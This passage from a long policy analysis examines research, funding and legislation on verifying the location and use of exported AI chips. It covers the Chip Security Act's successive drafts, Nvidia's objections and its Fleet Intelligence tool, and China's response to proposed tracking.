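With so many contributors, the report could cover topics from chip enclosures to the kind of institution that should oversee a treaty, and it runs to more than 160 pages. But the authors state that being listed does not mean agreeing with every claim, so a reader can't tell which of them endorse a particular technical judgement.

Georgetown's CSET relies more on permanent staff. Open Philanthropy, a funder, says its January 2019 grant "incubated" the think tank. CSET's first leader, Jason Matheny, had previously directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET has since grown to more than 50 full-time employees.

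Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, lead author on *Tracking AI Chips*, has a degree in policy and management and previously worked at the US House of Representatives and the Massachusetts Attorney General's office, according to a staff biography. Feldgoise also co-wrote an article on compute accounting in November 2022, before Shavit's paper came out. That background suits the report, which compares the costs of methods that others invented and recommends who should run them.

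### Results borrowed without their authors

Shavit's method for checking training records started from the proof-of-learning method of Jia and six colleagues. None of those seven is among the twenty people Shavit thanks. Computer-science teams working independently of the policy groups also did the later work at Stanford on making two training runs match and at Cambridge on testing a hidden model.

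Location checks draw on even older research. The 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues cites ten academic papers, published between 2001 and 2024, on locating machines or files over a network. None of the ten shares an author with the 2025 paper.

Borrowing results in this way is ordinary scientific practice, and it saved policy researchers years of work, but the borrowed methods often solve a slightly different problem. Jia and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to guard against model theft, not against developers hiding training runs. Without joint authorship, nobody has a clear reason to do the necessary adaptation. Cryptographers get little credit for meeting a regulator's requirements, and policy researchers usually can't write the proof.

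### Think tanks, non-profits and a small circle

Organisations outside universities supplied much of the data and many of the designs. Kumar and Manning, for example, fitted their forecast to 296 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, an independent institute, so the forecast's quality depended on Epoch AI's records.

In 2024 RAND published a report by Kulp, Heim and five others on chips whose built-in limits might exempt them from export licensing. Later researchers started from its designs for licences and limited clusters. IAPS published an early paper on locating chips by communication delay and an interim report on flexHEG, a design that puts a guarantee processor beside the AI chip. The Future of Life Institute employed Petrie, who led the flexHEG papers, and helped fund flexHEG research.

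Some of the same people worked on several of these projects. Aarne, at IAPS, co-wrote the CNAS report on governable chips, the IAPS location paper, the flexHEG papers, the *Open Problems* survey and the Oxford report. Fist advised Shavit, attended the 2024 workshop, and co-wrote the CNAS report and the Oxford-led paper on cloud providers.

A small circle of researchers can agree on terms quickly, which helped a new field, but its size also makes agreement look stronger than it is. O'Gara and colleagues cite the IAPS paper for delay-based location checks, and Longview Philanthropy cites the same paper when it calls the method possibly the most promising, so their endorsements count as little more than one opinion. CSET's preference for the method is better evidence because CSET compared the options using its own criteria and cost model.

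### Who paid

Philanthropists paid for most of the chip-security work whose funding is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* for the 2024 flexHEG round connected the subject to existing research on hardware security, cryptography and chip design. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $4.1 million, slightly more than it had planned. Added up by type of recipient, they show who each funder supported:

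| Recipients | Jaan Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Blake Borgeson | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies (Amodo Design, Earendil, TamperSec) | $2,699,000 | $0 | $333,000 | $3,032,000 |
| Universities (Southern California, Oregon State, Worcester Polytechnic with UMass Amherst) | $0 | $956,000 | $60,000 | $1,016,000 |
| Others (Mila, Center for AI Safety) | $0 | $44,000 | $7,000 | $51,000 |

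Universities received a quarter of the money, nearly all of it from the Future of Life Institute. All of Tallinn's contribution went to companies. (Some of the grants may not have gone ahead, as the fund itself warned.)

Some universities on the list had researchers at the workshop. Immler and Kulp were at Oregon State, which was due to receive $271,000. Berk Sunar and Patrick Schaumont of Worcester Polytechnic and Daniel Holcomb of UMass Amherst were among the ten participants who did not become authors, and their universities were due to share $233,000. The fund names institutions, not researchers, so this overlap doesn't prove that the workshop led to the grants, though the timing is consistent with it.

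These sums are enough to pay for research staff but not for a chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that even a verification network card, a much simpler device than a new AI chip, would cost $10 million or more, over twice the entire round.

Longview Philanthropy expected to award another $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call, and offered to pair applicants with collaborators. The call's four examples of mechanisms were the same four that O'Gara and colleagues had examined, so engineers could soon get paid to work on the workshop's agenda. But O'Gara, a lead author on the main paper about what to research, was also a program officer at Longview, one of the few organisations funding that research. Outsiders with different ideas may have found it harder to get them considered, although the call did invite other proposals.

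Policy analysis has received far more money. CSET reported that another $42 million from Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had brought its total funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. That total is about 24 times the flexHEG round, though CSET also studies biotechnology, the workforce and other subjects. Open Philanthropy also funded CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

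The two think tanks share a funder, which could be a reason to doubt that they reached their views independently, but they differed in emphasis. CNAS recommended location software, while CSET stressed how much the checks would miss. Technology companies also fund CSET. Its *Funding Policy* lists Google.org at between $1 million and $10 million, and Nvidia, whose chips the location report is largely about, at under $15,000, a gift too small to matter much.

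### Which claims became more precise

The hardware specialists changed the discussion of security most. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that a regulator might need only a small cryptographic module with a protected meter, rather than a full trusted execution environment. A simple component is also less likely to have hidden flaws.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND group took this further. They argued that designers must trade one task against the other if the same chip both runs the work and checks it, and that without a major effort such mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. A separate device avoids the trade-off. This conclusion is more useful than general advice to make chips secure, because a government can use it to decide what to order first.

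Policy needs also shaped how precisely engineers aimed to locate chips. Export-control officers mostly need to know which country a chip is in, and Longview Philanthropy turned this into a target of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. It also suggested a reply time under 5 milliseconds, which matches the upper end of that range because a signal in fibre can travel 500 kilometres and back in 5 milliseconds. Longview's call also identified a weakness in an early prototype, which trusted the server's ordinary processor instead of having the AI chip sign the reply.

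### Who was missing

The workshop paper lists ten authors and the Oxford report lists 27, none with a chip company as an affiliation. A designer at Nvidia or AMD would know how much space a secure meter takes up on a chip and when the next design can no longer be changed. Outsiders have to estimate both, which is one reason their timetables vary by several years. The RAND group consulted a hardware security expert, who told them it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. But one conversation can't replace a co-author who could try to persuade those companies.

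Chip designers were already working together elsewhere on some of the same parts. Shavit noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the small trusted circuit that checks a chip's firmware. The Oxford report also had no author with a Chinese affiliation, although China would be the other party to the most important agreements the report considers.

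The lack of chip designers seems to have shaped what researchers did next. By 2026 more of them were running experiments, including Kulp, who helped measure the power drawn by an Nvidia H200. Almost all of these experiments used power cables, a building's electricity supply or readings that Nvidia provides, because researchers can study those without a chipmaker's help.

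## How legislators, chipmakers and China responded

Researchers can't put a location check into every exported chip, but a law could require chipmakers to do it. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips, told Reuters of plans for such a bill. It would have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips, and it would keep chips without a proper licence from starting. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's chips already, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

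### From location checks to a choice of methods

Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in the Senate in May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also study further mechanisms, including ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips.

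The House sponsors, led by Republican Bill Huizenga, soon loosened the wording. A July redraft, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the 180 days to a year. An August amendment published by the U.S. House (2025) then changed the requirement from mechanisms that "implement" location verification to one that "permits" it.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, a week after the indictment in the Super Micro smuggling case, whose defendants included a co-founder of the company. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the count as 42–0. By then the bill required only that a mechanism show whether a chip had been illegally diverted, which an inspector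 with a list of serial numbers can do.

The most recent public wording is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June for inclusion in a larger bill. The table compares it with the first text.

| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement | Location verification on each exported chip | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
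| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years, then annually for three |
| Adopting what the study recommends | Commerce must | Commerce may |
| Disabling smuggled chips | A subject for the study | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
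| New hardware for location checks | Not excluded | Nothing directs Commerce to require it |
| Who must supply data for a register of chips | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |
| Waiver | None | Commerce can waive any requirement, under conditions |

The bill became stricter mainly in its rules for the register. Commerce could record the location and current user of every exported chip, and the June text lets it demand the information it needs from far more companies. The June text also makes any violation a violation of the main export-control statute.

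The text was weakened again between March and June. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June version says the rule "may include" that duty. This concession is larger than it looks, because if a chip is diverted before anyone switches it on, the only sign is a missing reply. The June text also limits the main requirement to whatever is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so weak recommendations would lead to a weak rule. The March text had applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable".

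If the law took effect in late December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to send Congress its recommendations, until late September to propose rules, and until the end of the year to finish them. Stronger mechanisms could wait until the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years for the study and two more to act on it. The 2025 text would have allowed three years in all. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, guesses that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but rightly notes that they are upper limits and Commerce could move faster.

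Commerce could use the waiver only if it made all three of these findings: that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. The third condition presumably concerns makers such as Huawei.

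The bill's sponsors hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it along with two other export-control bills. He had not signalled support for them before, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and they expected to release the full package within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the other two bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The bill looks likely to pass, though the negotiators may have changed its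 June wording.

### Would the permitted methods catch a smuggler?

The June text names three methods and leaves room for others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic "attestations" by a US-based company, one of its subsidiaries, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based checks through a "trusted landmark server", using software or firmware
- anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

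An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a cryptographic signature from the chip. The list includes inspections and delay-based checks, the two methods that met CSET's criteria. Company statements don't fit CSET's reasoning well, because owners would be vouching for themselves.

The bill partly answers this by accepting statements only from companies that keep continuous control of their chips, including during repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own data centre in Japan is unlikely to smuggle chips, and checking them every day would add little. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could reserve ping-based checks for resellers in countries with a record of diversion and accept statements from the big cloud companies, which would be a sensible use of limited staff. But the bill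 would also let Commerce accept the weakest method from nearly every company.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back before they arrive, or set out decoys like those in the Super Micro case. "Periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could mandate them in its regulations, but Congress would not have required it to.

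The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS, at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. The yearly cost of $2.4 million is about half a percent of the agency's annual budget request. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It doesn't include running landmark servers or sending inspectors abroad, so either exporters would have to pay for those or BIS would need more than ten extra staff. The office expected companies to have the required information readily available and to spend less than $214 million a year providing it, the level at which a federal mandate on business counts as large.

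### Nvidia's objection to back doors

In August 2025, Nvidia published a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that a hidden control in a chip can't be reserved for a trusted government, because hackers and hostile states will look for the same way in. He also argued that users can't fix a control wired into hardware the way they can patch a software flaw. He pointed to the failure of the Clipper chip in the 1990s, and rejected comparisons with phone-finding services because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

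This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against a location check, because a ping-based check gives the server no control over the chip. Still, every extra function gives attackers something to probe, and a function that only reports information today could gain other powers later. The first version of the bill lent that worry some support by calling for a study of how to alter smuggled chips.

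The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted the draft it examined as an outright prohibition on features that could weaken security or disable a chip without due process. The June wording is narrower, since it only says that the text does not require such mechanisms, and a neighbouring clause preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce already has.

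Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. Foster is also a sponsor of the existing bill, so chipmakers who call location checks a first step toward remote control can cite his plan in support.

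### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology needed years of further review and should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate.

The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale while its opponents are blocking its deployment. The fund is an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2024 workshop on chip mechanisms. The fund noted that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100, that engineers have measured network delay for decades, and that chips already report their temperature and power use. It considered adding location to those reports a minor change. It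 also quoted Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". In other campaign material, it stressed that the bill imposes no particular technology and that on-site audits would suit data centres with no outside connection.

Of the industry's three adjectives, "new" is mostly wrong, for the reason the Action Fund gave. "Untested" is partly right, because nobody has published a test against people trying to cheat across hundreds of thousands of chips. "Potentially infeasible" is the weakest, since a company that can't make ping-based checks work could use audits instead, if Commerce allowed it. Reliability would be a better argument for the industry, because a mechanism that wrongly reported even a small fraction of honest customers' chips as missing would create a lot of work for exporters and BIS.

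Foster said Nvidia representatives who worked on the technical questions had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor recounting an unrecorded conversation during a legislative fight, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But it agrees with Nvidia's public statements about software checks and with what the company did next.

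### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Foster said he never asked Nvidia's representatives why the company had not adopted such tools voluntarily.

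A year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company also began looking for a chief compliance officer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement.

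Huang had also changed his position on smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence" that Nvidia's AI chips were being diverted to China, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. At the December 2026 hearing he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing the chips. Nvidia has a financial stake in every version of these rules. Senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier measure on chip exports.

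The new requirement is the widest use of location checks announced so far, and it came before any law required it. It is still much narrower than what the researchers proposed. It covers one manufacturer and one class of buyer, leaving out resellers and ordinary companies that buy servers, and the tool's signed statements work only on newer chips. Nvidia also operates the system that might discredit its own sales, a conflict of interest CSET hoped to avoid by giving the job to a certified third party. Even so, the requirement will probably weaken the claim that a mandate is infeasible, because if the neoclouds can comply, other customers with the same chips can too.

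### Where research reached the law, and where it didn't

Neither the May 2025 text nor the June 2026 text cites a study, which is normal for a bill, but some of their terms come from the research. "Landmark server" is a term used by location researchers. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce would examine "workload verification methods", which are ways to check what a chip is computing. O'Gara, Kulp and their university co-authors analysed this mechanism, among others, the same year.

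That phrase is gone from the June text. The text requires a study of ways to prevent tampering and of any other method Commerce thinks appropriate for stopping unauthorised use. The study could cover meters or workload checks but doesn't have to. The Act would not cover chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, so it would not help anyone check the training compute that an American developer reports for a domestic run. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks, so the checks need not wait the years that a new circuit takes to reach production.

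The June text twice directs Commerce to seek the views of people from academic institutions. It also requires the department to compare the cost, feasibility and tamper resistance of different mechanisms, and to identify research directions that would make them more robust and incentives to promote that research. CSET's study covers much of that comparison. It appeared in September 2026, six months after the committee vote and three months after Huizenga's amendment, too late to influence either text but in time for Commerce's recommendations.

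Elsewhere, policy moved with little visible help from this research. The Super Micro indictment, rather than a technical result, made the bill urgent in March. In November, Commerce issued a rule on remote access to chips. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, whom a foreign intelligence effort had reportedly targeted. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November while an independent investigation continued, saying that input from senior officials gave it confidence that there was no security risk.

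The rule uses licensing alone to address the problem that location checks can't solve, which is forbidden customers using chips in permitted countries. BIS will have to learn who the customers are from cloud providers' records, much as Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in 2024, or from tips.

### China's reaction, and the objection from sovereignty

Supporters of the bill argued persuasively at home that the technology already existed inside Nvidia's chips, but Chinese officials took this as a warning. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and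 shutting them down remotely was mature.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that one existed. Reber's post appeared five days later and addressed customers in Beijing as much as legislators in Washington. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter. Suspicion of tracking can explain only part of this, because the US government had restricted the better chips and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy from Chinese suppliers.

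The episode supports one of Nvidia's claims, that merely proposing such functions can damage foreign trust in an American company. It also shows how the bill differs politically from the treaty proposals. Shavit proposes inspections for a Prover that has agreed to a rule, and the flexHEG design would be open to rival states. Under the Chip Security Act, one government would write the rules, keep the register and exempt the chips in its own territory.

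Friendly countries have reason to be uneasy too, since the register could list the location and user of every American AI chip in their data centres. The drafters seem to have expected this, as the June text requires Commerce to explain how its regulations would apply in countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay within their borders, and to be flexible where those laws demand it. A basic location check collects only a chip's identity and rough position. The user's identity is more sensitive, but no ping-based check needs it, so Commerce could answer part of the objection by collecting the two separately.

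Supporters offer foreign buyers the prospect of looser export controls in return. Under both texts, Commerce would recommend ways to loosen the controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, but it would not have to follow its own recommendations.

Chinese academics have been more open to verification than the summons suggests. In September 2024 scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, joined Western colleagues in Venice in signing a statement that called for research into how states could verify one another's claims about AI safety. Researchers in Hong Kong and Shenzhen have also co-written work on proofs of training and on the emissions of open models. None of this deals with inspecting chips under a treaty, and published work from mainland China on that subject appears scarce.

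### The United Nations and the US–China talks

In 2025, the UN Secretary-General's independent Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on verifying frontier AI. The board has no authority over member states, so the brief could bring the subject to diplomats' attention but could not commit any government to a verification mechanism. No UN body had adopted one by early December 2026.

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, met twice that autumn. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Trump over chip exports during President Xi's visit in September. That summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel relies on what each side chooses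 to report and gives neither a way to check the other's reports.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and China's leader had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of that commitment in any written statement from the talks, so a Verifier has no text to check compliance against.
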